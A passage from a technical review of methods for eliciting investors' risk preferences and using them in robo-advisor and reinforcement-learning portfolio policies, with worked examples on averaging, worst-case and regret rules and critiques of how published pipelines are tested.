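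Even so, it recovered risk aversion badly. The true values ranged from 1 to 10, and the estimates were too high by 4.33 on average, with a mean squared error of 29. None of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. If the six values in the simulation were equally common, giving every investor the average value would have produced a mean squared error of 9.6. The estimates of trading costs, which Cha and colleagues describe as highly identifiable, were too low by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 0.5, so guessing zero every time would have done about as well.

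Risk aversion is hard to estimate for very cautious investors partly because they hold similar portfolios. With the share fund from the earlier example, raising risk aversion from 7 to 10 lowers the best holding only from 18% to 12.5%, so a small disturbance in the portfolio leads to a large error in the estimate. The error does little harm for the same reason. If every estimate were 4.33 too high, the regret from the formula would be 0.03% a year for an investor with a true risk aversion of 10, but 0.73% a year, nearly half the benefit of the fund, for an investor with a true value of 2. Mean squared error for the parameter is therefore a poor guide to the harm done, since the same error causes about 25 times as much regret for the bolder investor.

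Cha and colleagues define a utility gap that would measure this harm directly, but they don't report a value for it. They do report that some types of investor lost 5 to 10% of their welfare in a different experiment, in which trading costs rose by 20% or volatility by 30% while preferences stayed the same. Those losses come from worse market conditions, so they shouldn't be used as an estimate of the harm from misjudging a client.

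They also prove a bound on cumulative regret. For an investor whose preferences don't change, regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of periods, so four times as many periods would at most double it. They conclude that estimation errors don't compound and that long-run efficiency holds even when the parameters are wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the persistent bias in their estimates. An estimate that stays wrong by the same amount adds roughly the same regret in every period, so four times as many periods would produce about four times the regret. The theorem's conditions don't rule out such an estimate. The bound is plausible for estimates that improve with more data, but their estimates of risk aversion didn't improve.

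### Asking the client to describe the result

Dai, Liang and Liu have a more encouraging result. Their client states goals such as "I want a 90% chance of finishing with more than 80,000", rather than choosing between gambles as in the pipeline for distortion riskmetrics. The program joins these points into a full probability distribution of final wealth and works out the trades that would deliver it. It also rejects goals that the starting wealth can't pay for, such as a 99% chance of multiplying the client's money by a hundred.

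The method relies on the Black–Scholes model, a standard description of markets in which trading is continuous, prices follow a known random process, and an investor can construct any pattern of payoffs they can afford. In this model, any pattern that uses the whole budget and never pays less when the market does better is the best choice for some expected-utility investor, whose utility function is unique up to a change of scale. The program can therefore infer the utility function from the payoffs, as well as compute the portfolio from the utility function.

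Dai and colleagues prove that as the client gives more goals, spaced more closely, the fitted wealth, portfolio and utility function approach the ones the client has in mind. If the desired pattern is smooth, the error in wealth with $n$ goals shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

Elicitation errors are less dangerous in this design because the client describes the distribution that the policy will produce, so the optimiser doesn't apply an objective learned from one set of gambles to very different ones. But the theorem assumes that clients state their goals exactly and that the market model is right. It has no choice model, and it gives no guarantee for a client who says 90% but would have said 80% the next day. If shares turn out to have a lower expected return than the model assumes, the client won't get the distribution they asked for.

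Even with exact information, an approximation that converges can leave a large error in the worst states. Dai and colleagues approximate the utility function $\ln x - 1/x$, where $x$ is wealth, by joining pieces of logarithmic functions. The $-1/x$ term makes the investor more cautious as wealth approaches zero, where the optimal share of risky assets falls to 25%. The approximate policy holds close to 50% there because its lowest piece is logarithmic. Using more pieces confines the error to lower levels of wealth but never removes it. The error has the same effect as underestimating risk aversion by half, so by the earlier formula it cancels the whole benefit of the risky asset, about 1.6% a year in this market. Clients reach those levels only after losing nearly everything, which happens so rarely that the error has almost no effect on an average over all outcomes.

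## Can the policy allow for doubt about the elicited objective?

Liu and colleagues' second stage receives the same input whether the leading candidate had a final probability of 51% or 99%. A more careful pipeline would also pass on this uncertainty, which can be used in several ways.

Suppose that, after the client answers the questions, we assign a probability of 0.7 to their objective being CVaR at 90% and 0.3 to it being CVaR at 95%. The client faces a 5% chance of losing 20 and can insure any share $w$ of that loss for a certain payment of $14w$. Full cover is expensive at 14 for an average loss of 1, but both objectives depend only on the worst outcomes. CVaR at 90% is $10+4w$, so a client with that objective wants no cover, while CVaR at 95% is $20-6w$, so a client with that objective wants full cover.

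| Share insured | CVaR at 90% | CVaR at 95% | Average, weighted 0.7 and 0.3 | Higher of the two scores | Higher of the two regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 13 | 20 | 6 |
| 60% | 12.4 | 16.4 | 13.6 | 16.4 | 2.4 |
| All | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 4 |

A policy that trusts the best estimate buys no cover, and if the estimate is wrong, the regret is 6.

### Averaging the objectives

The easiest alternative is to minimise the average score. A distortion riskmetric is linear in its distortion function, so if candidate $\ell$ has probability $Q_\ell$,

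$$\sum_\ell Q_\ell\,\rho_{h_\ell}(L)=\rho_{\bar h}(L),\qquad \bar h=\sum_\ell Q_\ell\,h_\ell.$$

The average is itself a distortion riskmetric, so the second stage can optimise it unchanged. In the example, $\bar h(0.05)=0.7\times0.5+0.3\times1=0.65$, so the uninsured loss has a score of $20\times0.65=13$. The optimal policy under the average therefore also buys no cover. It would switch to full cover if the probability of CVaR at 95% rose above 0.4.

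The accuracy of the probabilities therefore matters. With a learning rate of 0.2, a lead of four answers gives roughly the 0.7 and 0.3 in the example. A lead of two gives about 0.6 and 0.4, which is just enough for the average to favour full cover. With a learning rate of 2.2, either lead would leave the second candidate with too little probability to affect the decision. A policy based only on the leading candidate would be the same in all these cases.

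A worse problem is that the client's answers don't determine the scale of $h$. If the program doubled the function for CVaR at 95%, the answers and the probabilities would stay the same, but the average score would become $19-0.8w$ and the policy would buy full cover.

Functions that end at 1 have a natural scale. Such a function gives a guaranteed loss of 5 a score of 5, so its score for any gamble is the guaranteed loss that the client would find equally bad, which economists call the certainty equivalent. All the scores are then amounts of money, so averaging them makes sense. Cheng and colleagues' risk measures have this property because each is a mixture of CVaRs whose weights add up to 1. Averaging such mixtures gives another mixture of the same kind.

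Seven of Liu and colleagues' 19 candidates, including the inter-quantile range, end at 0 instead and score every certain loss at 0, so a gamble with a positive score has no certainty equivalent. A designer could rescale these functions so that their highest value is 1, but nothing the client said supports that choice of scale. Replacing the inter-quantile range with the mean plus some multiple of the range would be better, because that function ends at 1 and the program could use questions to find the multiple.

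### Certainty equivalents for utilities

Expected-utility models have the same difficulty in a more obvious form, because a portfolio chosen by averaging disutilities would depend on the unit of currency. In the standard model, an investor with risk aversion 2 and final wealth $x$ has a disutility of $1/x$, while one with risk aversion 5 has $1/(4x^4)$. For wealth of \$100,000 counted in dollars, the second disutility is so small that the first would almost entirely determine the average. Counted in millions of dollars, the disutilities are 10 and 2,500, so the average would depend mostly on the second.

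De Gennaro Aquino, Desmettre and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium investment under dynamic preference uncertainty*, avoid this by averaging certainty equivalents. The investor knows today's risk aversion but not what it will be at the end of the investment period. For each possible final level of risk aversion, they compute the expected utility of final wealth and convert it into a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed wealth that would be equally good. They then apply another function $v$ to these amounts and average the results.

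When $v$ is the logarithm and changes in risk aversion are unrelated to share prices, the best share of wealth to hold in the risky asset is

$$\frac{m}{\sigma^2\,E[\gamma_T]},$$

where $m$ is the asset's average return above cash, $\sigma$ its standard deviation, and $\gamma_T$ the final risk aversion. This is the usual formula with the expected risk aversion in place of a known one. It also holds for a client whose risk aversion is fixed but unknown, if the policy keeps a constant share in the asset, because the growth rate of the certainty equivalent is linear in risk aversion. Take the share fund from the earlier portfolio example ($m=5\%$, $\sigma=20\%$) and a client whose risk aversion is 2 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3. The best estimate of 2 would put 62.5% of the client's wealth in the fund. The average of 3.8 puts in 33%.

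The function $v$ also lets a designer express a dislike of the doubt itself. In the insurance decision, buying no cover produces a score of 10 or 20 depending on which objective is right, while full cover produces 14 either way. Minimising the average of the squared scores leads to insuring about 36% of the loss, and higher powers lead to more cover. The client's answers don't determine $v$, however, because every question concerns doubt about losses rather than doubt about the client's own preferences.

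### Preparing for the worst objective

A much more cautious rule ignores the probabilities and minimises the highest score that any plausible objective gives. *Preference Elicitation and Robust Optimization with Multi-Attribute Quasi-Concave Choice Functions* (2018) describes this approach, which its field calls preference-robust optimisation. In the version for risk measures by Delage and Li, the client compares pairs of risky losses. If the client preferred $L_k$ to $U_k$ in question $k$, the policy solves

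$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\rho\in\mathcal R}\ \rho(L^\pi),\qquad \mathcal R=\{\rho:\ \rho(L_k)\le\rho(U_k)\ \text{for every } k\}.$$

The set $\mathcal R$ contains only risk measures with general properties such as convexity, which means that diversifying never adds risk. Their scale must also be fixed, because otherwise repeatedly doubling $\rho$ could make the inner maximum grow without limit.

In the insurance example, this rule selects full cover. It would do the same if CVaR at 95% had a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.3. Under Liu and colleagues' update, no candidate's probability reaches zero, so the rule would keep guarding against all 19 candidates unless the designer chose a cut-off.

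The rule becomes even more cautious when the set is larger. Suppose $\mathcal R$ contains every distortion risk measure whose function $h$ never falls and ends at 1. If a client chooses option A, the certain loss of 2, over option B, the 10% chance of losing 15, then $h(0.1)$ is at least 2/15. The function that equals 1 everywhere above zero satisfies this condition and scores each policy by its largest possible loss, so the chosen policy prepares for the worst outcome, however unlikely. More cautious choices can't change this, because they only raise the lower limit on $h$. The policy will take risks only if the client accepts some during the questions, which puts an upper limit on $h$. For example, if the client also accepts B to avoid a certain loss of 6, then $h(0.1)$ is at most 0.4, the uninsured loss of 20 scores at most 8, and the policy stops buying cover.

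Averaging over a finite list offers no protection if the true objective isn't on it. The larger set may still contain that objective because it includes every measure with certain general properties. Those properties are restrictive, though, as only three of Liu and colleagues' 19 candidates, the CVaRs, are both convex and never lower for a larger loss. A single mistaken answer can also exclude the true objective from the set, and two contradictory answers can leave the set empty.

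In *Preference Robust Generalized Shortfall Risk Measure Based on the Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Zhang and Xu (2021) extend the approach to clients who distort both losses and probabilities. They take the worst case over both kinds of distortion and show that linear programming can compute it under moderate conditions. The set of possible distortions shrinks as the client answers more questions.

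*Inverse Optimization of Convex Risk Functions* (Li, 2016) chooses from a similar set less pessimistically. The adviser supplies a reference risk function, and the program finds the closest risk function that agrees with the client's comparisons and makes the client's past portfolios optimal. In Li's simulations, the reference gives a weight of 20% to the mean and 80% to CVaR at 90%, while the client's true objective is the entropic risk measure. In a small two-asset example, the fitted function differs from the reference near the observed portfolio but keeps much of its shape elsewhere. This is sensible when the policy will produce losses like those the client has already chosen, but the scores for unfamiliar losses come mostly from the adviser's initial guess.

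### Keeping the largest regret small

Worst-case scoring has an odd feature: it can sacrifice a lot under one objective for a small gain under another, because it compares only the highest scores. Li mentions work by Boutilier and colleagues in 2006 that minimised the largest regret over a set of utility functions instead. For risk objectives, the rule is

$$\min_\pi\ \max_\ell\ \Big[\rho_\ell(L^\pi)-\min_{\pi'}\rho_\ell(L^{\pi'})\Big].$$

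In the insurance decision, the regret is $4w$ under CVaR at 90% and $6(1-w)$ under CVaR at 95%. The two are equal at $w=0.6$, so the policy insures 60% of the loss and has a regret of 2.4 whichever objective is right. Minimising the average regret would give the same result as minimising the average score, because the term subtracted from the score to get the regret doesn't depend on the policy.

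Regret depends on scale too. Doubling the function for CVaR at 95% would raise the insured share to 75%. Dividing each regret by the largest regret any available policy could have under the same objective removes this dependence and leads to 50% cover. This also works for the inter-quantile range. But it treats the worst mistake under each objective as equally serious, even if one would ruin the client and another would hardly matter. Adding a terrible policy that nobody would choose could also change the recommendation.

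For the client with a risk aversion of 2 or 8, the regret rule puts 31% in the fund, which is the best share for a risk aversion of 4, the geometric mean of the two values. Averaging gives almost the same share, 33%, while the worst-case rule uses a risk aversion of 8 and invests only 16%. With a mean-variance objective, the choice between averaging and regret therefore matters much less than using either one instead of the best estimate. The insurance decision is harder because the average score is a straight line in $w$, so averaging always selects one extreme or the other.

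The regret rule takes a lot of computation because the program must find the best score for each objective before it can calculate any regrets. With 19 candidates, it would have to train 19 policies before starting on the final one. If one of those policies were poorly trained, the program would underestimate the regret under that objective. For both the worst-case and the regret rule, the final training can alternate between improving the policy for a weighted average of the objectives and shifting weight towards the objective on which the policy currently does worst. The same optimiser can handle each weighted average, since it is still a distortion riskmetric, but this procedure may not find the best policy.

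I think averaging is the best default when the candidates share a scale and the probabilities are reasonably accurate. The regret rule is safer when the probabilities can't be trusted. The worst-case rule suits a client for whom too much risk would be disastrous and too little would only be disappointing.

### Asking when the answer could change the policy

The program can ask more questions instead of compromising between objectives. In the insurance decision, the policy that buys no cover has an average regret of $0.3\times6=1.8$, so finding out which objective is right would be worth 1.8 to the client. A question whose answer may be wrong is worth less.

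Suppose the client answers correctly 90% of the time. An answer that favours CVaR at 95% raises the probability of that objective from 0.3 to 0.79, and the policy switches to full cover. Asking the question reduces average regret by about 1.3, to 0.46. If the client is right only 60% of the time, the same answer raises the probability to 0.39, just below the 0.4 at which the policy would switch, so one question alone does not reduce regret. Two such questions together reduce it by 0.2, because two answers in favour of CVaR at 95% would change the decision. A program that looks only one question ahead can therefore stop asking too early.

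Liu and colleagues choose the question that best separates the two leading candidates, whether or not the difference affects the policy. If both candidates led to the same trades, further questions to separate them would waste the client's time.

Alsabah and colleagues do include a penalty for using the client's time when their robo-advisor decides each month whether to invest or to ask the client to choose a portfolio. The market can have low, medium or high volatility, and the client's risk aversion can differ between these states. The client's choice in any month reflects a risk aversion that varies at random around the true value. The robo-advisor calculates the risk aversion that would make the chosen portfolio optimal and averages these estimates for each market state. After a fixed number of questions in a state, it stops asking and uses the average whenever that state returns.

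In the simulation, each question costs 0.08% of the portfolio, based on an hour's work at the median American income and an average account of \$37,500. Risk aversion ranges from 2.2 to 8.3, and the simulated client's errors are as large as 3 in either direction. With five questions per state, the robo-advisor took about two years to come close to the yearly performance of one that knew the client's risk aversion from the start. Over five years it did better than a client who chose a portfolio alone every month, even when the client's time cost nothing, because it averaged out the client's mistakes.

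Five questions are far fewer than the almost 25,000 that one of their general bounds requires to identify risk aversion to the nearest 0.1 with 95% confidence in one market state. But the client doesn't need that much precision. After five answers the typical error is about 0.8. For a client with a true risk aversion of 5 in the medium-volatility market, this error causes a regret of roughly 0.005% a month, a sixteenth of the cost of one more question. A sixth answer would reduce this regret by about a sixth, so it would take around eight years in the same market state to repay its cost.

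The results also depend on the favourable assumptions that the program knows the distribution of returns and that the client's errors average to zero. The main comparison is with someone who spends an hour every month choosing a portfolio, which few small investors do. A comparison with an ordinary questionnaire at the start would have shown more clearly how much the repeated questions add. Another limitation is that the program always asks five times, even if the first two answers agree, and never asks again if the client later changes.

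### Clients whose preferences change

*Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) studies a client whose risk aversion changes with age, personal circumstances and the economy. The robo-advisor can observe the market at any time, but it learns about personal changes only when it contacts the client. More frequent contact gives it newer information but also picks up more of the client's trend-chasing. Clients understate their risk aversion after a good month and overstate it after a bad one.

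An example shows why there is a best frequency for contacting clients. Suppose the squared error from outdated information grows by 0.1 for each month between contacts, and the squared error from trend-chasing is 0.9 divided by the number of months between contacts, because good and bad returns cancel out over longer periods. The total is 1.0 for monthly contact, 0.6 for contact every three months and about 1.3 for yearly contact. If trend-chasing errors were twice as large, their square would be four times as large and the best interval would rise from three months to six. In their own model, Capponi and colleagues prove that a single frequency minimises the error for a given level of bias. This frequency is lower for clients with more bias and higher for clients whose circumstances change faster. They point to Wealthfront, an American robo-advisor, which allows only one change of risk score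 a month and suggests that clients who try to change it more than three times a year find another manager.

A policy can also adjust for changes in risk aversion before they happen. If a client becomes less risk averse after gains and more so after losses, a good month leads to larger shareholdings and higher expected returns later. Current gains and later returns then move together, which makes final wealth more variable. Capponi and colleagues' policy therefore holds fewer shares from the start. In De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues' numerical examples, risk aversion tends to rise with share prices, so the adjustment increases the shareholding instead.

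Capponi and colleagues go further and suggest that the robo-advisor should sometimes resist the client's wishes. Clients tend to sell shares in recessions, when the expected reward for holding them is higher. Keeping the same proportion of wealth in shares would improve the Sharpe ratio, the average return above cash divided by its standard deviation. That is a good reason to resist a temporary panic. But if the client has really become more risk averse, perhaps because their job is at risk, the larger holding is worse by their true objective despite the higher Sharpe ratio. The robo-advisor would need evidence of whether the client is panicking or has become more risk averse, and the portfolio's performance can't provide it.

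### One policy for many objectives

All this is impractical if each new estimate requires retraining. In Capponi and colleagues' model, the investment rule takes the current estimate of risk aversion as an input, alongside the state of the market. When the client reports a new value, the program looks up a different action. Alsabah and colleagues' rule works the same way. The simplest example is the formula $m/(\gamma\sigma^2)$, which gives the best holding for any value of risk aversion $\gamma$.

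A neural network can learn a rule like this for distortion riskmetrics. The designer adds a description of the objective to the network's inputs, such as the values of $h$ at 20 points, and draws a different objective at random for each training run. The objectives drawn should include averages of the candidates, so that the network can also handle $\bar h$. The quantile network needs the same extra input, because the policy's distribution of losses depends on the objective it receives. For VaR, the quantile recursion described earlier already produces the best action for every level in a single calculation.

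Training one network for all the objectives leaves fewer runs for each. If the program spreads 1,000 runs evenly over 19 objectives, each gets about 53, and for CVaR at 90% only about five of those fall in the tail. The network can apply what it learns about one objective to similar ones, but its decisions may also change gradually where they should change suddenly. In the insurance example, the correct cover under averaging jumps from none to full when the probability of CVaR at 95% passes 0.4, while a network is likely to recommend partial cover on both sides of that point. Liu and colleagues train a separate policy for each objective, so their experiments don't show how well a shared one would do.

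With static risk, the program should also wait until the next period before it applies a corrected estimate. The policy's action on day five of a ten-day period is part of a plan for the whole period, based on the same objective guiding the first four days. Switching objectives partway through combines parts of two plans, and the result may not be optimal for either objective. In Liu and colleagues' trading problem, the wait would be at most ten days.

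A shared policy would also reduce the computation needed to choose questions. Before asking a question, the program could give the network the objective that each possible answer would lead to and compare the resulting trades. If the trades are the same, it can skip the question.

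## How are these pipelines tested against a person's true risk preferences?

Published tests of these pipelines use four measures: whether the first stage recovers the person's objective, whether the recovered objective predicts choices the program hasn't seen, how much regret the final policy has under the true objective, and how well the policy performs in the market. A pipeline can do well on one measure and badly on another. The client cares most about regret under the true objective, which is also the hardest to measure.

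### What each measure can show

Recovery of a person's true objective is easy to measure when the person is simulated, because the researcher chose that objective. Liu and colleagues measure it in their elicitation simulations. It can't be measured directly for real people, because nobody knows their true objective, and it doesn't show how much harm a mistake would do. Summaries of recovery also need checking against the detailed results. In a second set of simulations, with shocks to volatility or trading costs, Cha and colleagues found that their 95% confidence intervals contained the investor's true risk aversion only 39% and 32% of the time. In their discussion, they nevertheless describe coverage as close to 95% in most cases.

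Predicting held-out choices is a test that can be used with real people, and the driving experiments used a version of it. But human error limits the possible score. If a person follows their own objective 90% of the time, a program that has found this objective exactly will predict 90% of new choices, while a program with a wrong objective that agrees with the true one on 95% of questions will predict 86%. That gap would reach two standard errors only with about 225 held-out choices. The few questions on which the two objectives disagree may be the ones that most resemble what the policy will produce, so a random sample of questions is a weak test.

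True-objective regret weights each mistake by the harm it does. To calculate it, researchers need to know the true objective and the best policy for it, or at least a very good one.

The weakness of market performance as a test is that it uses no information about the client. The Sharpe ratio, for example, ranks a set of policies the same way for everyone. It can show that a policy trades well, but not that the policy suits one client better than another.

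### The S&P 500 experiment

Liu and colleagues test their two stages separately, which they say makes the assessment of each more transparent. It also helps to locate faults. For the second stage, they use 5,342 daily closing prices of the S&P 500 from January 2005 to March 2026, the first 4,333 for training and the last 1,009 for testing. A ten-day window that moves forward one day at a time gives 1,000 test paths. They count the market as a bear market once the index has fallen 19% from its latest peak, and as a bull market once it has risen 24% from its latest trough.

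The thousand paths come from overlapping ten-day windows, and neighbouring windows share nearly all their days. The test period contains only about 100 separate windows, so about five independent observations lie in a 5% tail. If losses were normally distributed, an estimate of CVaR at 95% from 100 separate windows would have a standard error of about 12%. Reducing that to 5% would take around 570 separate windows, or 23 years of trading. Overlapping windows add some information, but far less than ten times as much. The conditional objective scores bull and bear markets separately, which leaves fewer observations for each. If a quarter of the windows fell in a bear market, the 5% tail there would contain about one independent observation.

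Splitting the data by date also causes a problem because in January 2024 the index passed the highest level it had reached before the training data ended in early 2022. The policy network takes the index value as an input, so unless the code rescales prices, the network has to trade at levels outside its training data on about half of the test days. The trained policies tend to buy at low prices and sell at high ones, so they might have bet against the index for much of a period in which it mostly rose.

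The paper presents its results as maps of the policy's position at each combination of wealth and price, from fully short (a bet that the index will fall) to fully long. It reports no losses or risk scores for the 1,000 test paths. The policies buy in more states in bear markets. Range value at risk between 50% and 90%, which ignores the worst tenth of losses, produces the largest buying region. The policy for CVaR at 95% goes short in more states than the policy for CVaR at 90%, and Liu and colleagues describe this as greater conservatism.

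That last interpretation is doubtful. A short position can lose as much as a long one of the same size, and Liu and colleagues note that short positions lose money when prices rebound. A more cautious policy would take smaller positions in both directions. The maps also can't show that the objective caused the differences. When the level of the inter-quantile range rises from 90% to 95%, the boundary between buying and selling moves up at very low wealth and down elsewhere. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a shift from reducing losses to reducing profits, but a similar explanation could fit the opposite pattern. Training several policies for the same objective from different random starts would show how much the maps vary by chance. This check is especially important because the final reward printed in the paper gives the policy no information about the objective.

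The range objectives allow a stricter test that needs no further training. Never trading scores zero, the lowest possible, so the range a trained policy produces on the test paths is exactly its regret on those paths. For example, if a policy kept all of the starting wealth of 300,000 in the index and daily returns had a standard deviation of 1%, the gap between the 10% and 90% quantiles of its ten-day result would be about 24,000. Without published scores, it is impossible to say how far the trained policies are from the known optimum. Not trading is also a useful baseline for VaR and CVaR, where it again scores zero and any policy with a positive score is worse.

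Liu and colleagues also had almost everything needed for one complete test of the pipeline. In one of their elicitation simulations, the true objective was CVaR at 95%, but the algorithm settled on CVaR at 90%. In the second stage, they trained a policy for each objective. Scoring both policies by CVaR at 95% on the same paths would have measured how much that error hurts the client. They report no such comparison for this pair or any other.

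### The Wang and Yu backtest

Wang and Yu do report results for their complete pipeline, which trains a policy to reach an inferred target return. They tested it on random selections of 5 to 200 stocks over the period from April 2016 to February 2021, with 100 selections of each size. One baseline optimises a portfolio at the start of each year and holds it, and the other re-optimises every quarter. The table gives the results for three of the six portfolio sizes. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low.

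| Stocks | Strategy | Return after costs | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Pipeline | 17.5% | 13.5% | 1.30 | 41.2% |
| 5 | Buy and hold | 18.1% | 19.4% | 0.93 | 40.1% |
| 5 | Quarterly | 19.3% | 22.1% | 0.87 | 38.2% |
| 50 | Pipeline | 19.3% | 17.3% | 1.11 | 41.2% |
| 50 | Buy and hold | 21.7% | 20.4% | 1.06 | 41.0% |
| 50 | Quarterly | 20.7% | 24.8% | 0.83 | 39.6% |
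| 200 | Pipeline | 18.4% | 16.5% | 1.11 | 41.1% |
| 200 | Buy and hold | 22.4% | 22.9% | 0.97 | 38.6% |
| 200 | Quarterly | 19.5% | 21.9% | 0.89 | 40.1% |

At all six sizes, the pipeline had the highest Sharpe ratio, but also a lower return than buy-and-hold and a deeper maximum drawdown than either baseline. The best strategy therefore depends on the client. If the client has a mean-variance objective and the figures in the table are yearly, the pipeline beats buy-and-hold with 200 stocks only when the client's coefficient of risk aversion is above about 3.2. Under the same assumptions, the threshold is 4.1 with 50 stocks and 0.6 with 5. A client concerned mainly with maximum drawdown would choose a baseline at every size.

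The comparison also can't show whether the elicitation stage was useful, because both baselines use the same inferred target as the pipeline. Any advantage must come from how the strategies invest to meet that target. The pipeline trades daily and spreads money widely, while the baselines estimate average returns from two years of prices and often put all the money in two or three of the five stocks.

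Client preferences have little influence on the final policy. Wang and Yu trained many versions with different settings and kept the one with the highest Sharpe ratio on validation data, although the stated aim was to minimise variance at a given return. An equal-weight portfolio is the obvious missing baseline, since the S&P 500 stood in for the investor and some of the selected policies had converged to equal weights. It needs no questions, past holdings or training. If it had a similar Sharpe ratio, this test would show no benefit from the inferred target.

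The targets may also contain a little hindsight. As described, the target for the year from April 2016 comes from estimates for that year's four quarters, which an adviser wouldn't have had when the year began. This probably made little difference, because the targets range only from 14.5% to 18.0%. It would have been more relevant to report how closely each year's return matched its target, and at what variance.

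### Simulated users and grid worlds

With a simulated user, researchers can compare the recommended policy with the one the user's true objective would produce. Alsabah and colleagues did this for their robo-advisor, and Tung and colleagues did it for single actions by a robot. Chen and Liu (2024), in *A Robo-Advisor System*, do the same for a portfolio, using ordinary optimisation instead of reinforcement learning. Users choose between gambles, such as a 1% chance of 500,000 and a 50% chance of 5,000. The program then finds utility functions consistent with all their choices and selects a pessimistic, an optimistic and an intermediate one. It uses ratings from earlier users to pick informative questions. With 20 questions chosen this way, the average distance between the intermediate function and the true one was 0.056, compared with 0.077 for random questions.

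Chen and Liu test the portfolios by simulating an investment of 10,000 in five exchange-traded funds and cash between 2017 and 2023, with new holdings every seven days. They compare the performance of the portfolios from the three elicited functions with that of a portfolio from the true function. The true function is the right benchmark, but they shouldn't judge the portfolios by performance, since one built on a mistaken objective can easily earn more than the one the user would prefer. Each portfolio's expected utility under the true function would be a better measure.

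The simulated user is also too tolerant of risk to make this a demanding test. The true utility function has a constant absolute risk aversion of 0.00001, which makes the user noticeably cautious about prizes of 500,000. But if the portfolio's daily standard deviation is 100, the risk reduces its value to the user by only about 0.05 a day, while an average gain might be 4. A program that assumed the user was risk neutral would recommend nearly the same holdings. Close agreement between the elicited and true portfolios would therefore be weak evidence that the program had learned the user's attitude to risk. Chen and Liu also tried the system with 3 and then 60 people to check that it was practical, but real people have no known utility function to use as a benchmark.

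In *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023) call an agent risk-aligned if it acts according to its user's risk preference. They designed experiments in simple grid worlds to test this and ran them on a well-known agent that learns from human comparisons (Christiano et al., 2017). They identify two shortcomings in agents of this kind. The comparisons may contain no information about risk because of how the questions are structured, and the reinforcement learning algorithm does not explicitly account for risk.

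One possible test offers an agent a detour with a certain loss of 2 or a shortcut with a 10% chance of losing 15. An agent that minimises the average loss takes the shortcut for every user, even those who minimise CVaR at 90% and would prefer the detour. A tester can learn more by varying the chance of the loss and noting when the agent switches to the detour. The switching point shows the attitude to risk the agent is acting on, even if its designers intended a different one. Someone who minimises the mean switches when the chance of the loss exceeds 13.3%, while someone who minimises CVaR at 90% switches at 1.3%.

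In a small grid world, a computer can also find the exact best policy for each risk objective, so the regret can be calculated rather than estimated. A system that does well there may still fail in a market, but a poor result probably points to a flaw in the system.

### Tests with people

Most human studies of learned preferences aren't about risk, but their designs are useful. In *CRED* (2026), 25 people chose between pairs of robot trajectories in tabletop and navigation tasks. The researchers correlated the inferred rewards with the true ones to measure recovery. The true rewards seem to have come from the task instructions, because the paper suggests that a few outliers may have been participants who didn't follow the instructions.

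*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) extends the same idea to the final policy. The researchers taught participants the rules and the reward function of a task, so they knew what the participants were supposed to want. They then collected preferences between short pieces of behaviour, learned a reward from them and checked whether it led to near-optimal performance. Preferences from participants trained to judge each piece by regret, meaning how far it fell short of the best possible decisions, led to near-optimal performance more often than those of a control group. Training people to add up the rewards in each piece worked comparatively poorly.

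Researchers could test risk objectives in a similar way by paying people according to an objective the researchers set. Each participant might choose a portfolio and receive a fixed fee minus that portfolio's average loss in the worst tenth of cases. The payment is certain once they have chosen, so their own attitude to risk doesn't affect what they should do. Researchers would know that the true objective is CVaR at 90%, and participants would still get tired, misread things and make real mistakes. This would test the choice model much better than simulated errors do, but it wouldn't show whether anyone's own preferences take the form of a distortion riskmetric.

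A test of people's own preferences depends on when they are asked. *RLHS* (2025) compared AI systems by the true utility participants received and by their ratings in hindsight, and its training method did better than the standard one on both. Asking in hindsight is useful when people can't judge advice until they see its consequences. With risky choices, however, hindsight ratings reflect luck as well as the quality of the decision. If a policy picks option B for a group of people, 90% of them will lose nothing, and many will be happy with that result even if they would have refused the gamble beforehand.

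Wang and Wong's robo-advisor describes an investment's possible gains and losses and their probabilities, and the client rates how well it fits before the outcome is known. If the rating is below the client's threshold, the program infers a new value of risk aversion from it and makes another proposal. Otherwise it stops. Wang and Wong prove that if the program averages these inferred values and the errors in them average to zero, the probability of acceptance approaches 1. They support this with numerical examples rather than a human trial. Acceptance is a practical measure because it doesn't require the exact value of risk aversion. But a client may accept a proposal only because they haven't seen a better one, so a high acceptance rate doesn't rule out substantial regret.

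Other studies measure whether personalised systems behave differently for different people. *Drive My Way* (2026) reports clear differences in driving metrics between the drivers its system imitates, and human evaluators rated how well its trajectories matched requested styles. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), a new method for training reward models led to more distinct racing behaviour in the video game Gran Turismo 7. Personalisation requires such differences, but a test also has to check that each policy is matched with the right person, because a pipeline that gave the most cautious policy to the boldest client would produce equally distinct behaviour.

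### What a sufficient test would include

A good test would start with simulated clients and train one policy for each objective, then score every policy on every objective. Suppose only three policies are available. The first loses 60 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, the second loses 205 with probability 0.04 and 5 otherwise, and the third always loses 12. The first is the best choice for the mean, the second for VaR at 95% and the third for CVaR at 95%. The table shows the regret of each policy when the client has a different objective.

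| Policy trained for | Client minimises mean | Client minimises VaR at 95% | Client minimises CVaR at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 55 | 48 |
| VaR at 95% | 7 | 0 | 153 |
| CVaR at 95% | 6 | 7 | 0 |

The zeros on the diagonal show that each policy is the best for its own objective. In a real test, an entry smaller than the diagonal one in the same column would mean that training had failed. The off-diagonal entries show which mistakes are dangerous. Giving the VaR policy to a client who minimises CVaR has a regret of 153, while the opposite mistake has a regret of only 7.

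The matrix can also be used to judge whether elicitation is worthwhile. Suppose the three types of client are equally common and the first stage identifies the right objective 90% of the time, with its mistakes split evenly between the other two. The pipeline's average regret is then 4.6, compared with 34.3 if everyone received the risk-neutral mean policy and 4.3 if everyone received the CVaR policy without answering any questions. In this example, the pipeline is far better than a risk-neutral baseline but slightly worse than a sensible default. A test therefore needs at least three baselines: a policy trained on the true objective, a risk-neutral policy and the best single default. In markets where the policy can choose not to trade, not trading should be a baseline too.

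The next step is to find out where the regret comes from. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the true objective $\rho^*$, $\pi_{e}$ the best policy for the elicited objective, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that training actually produces. Then

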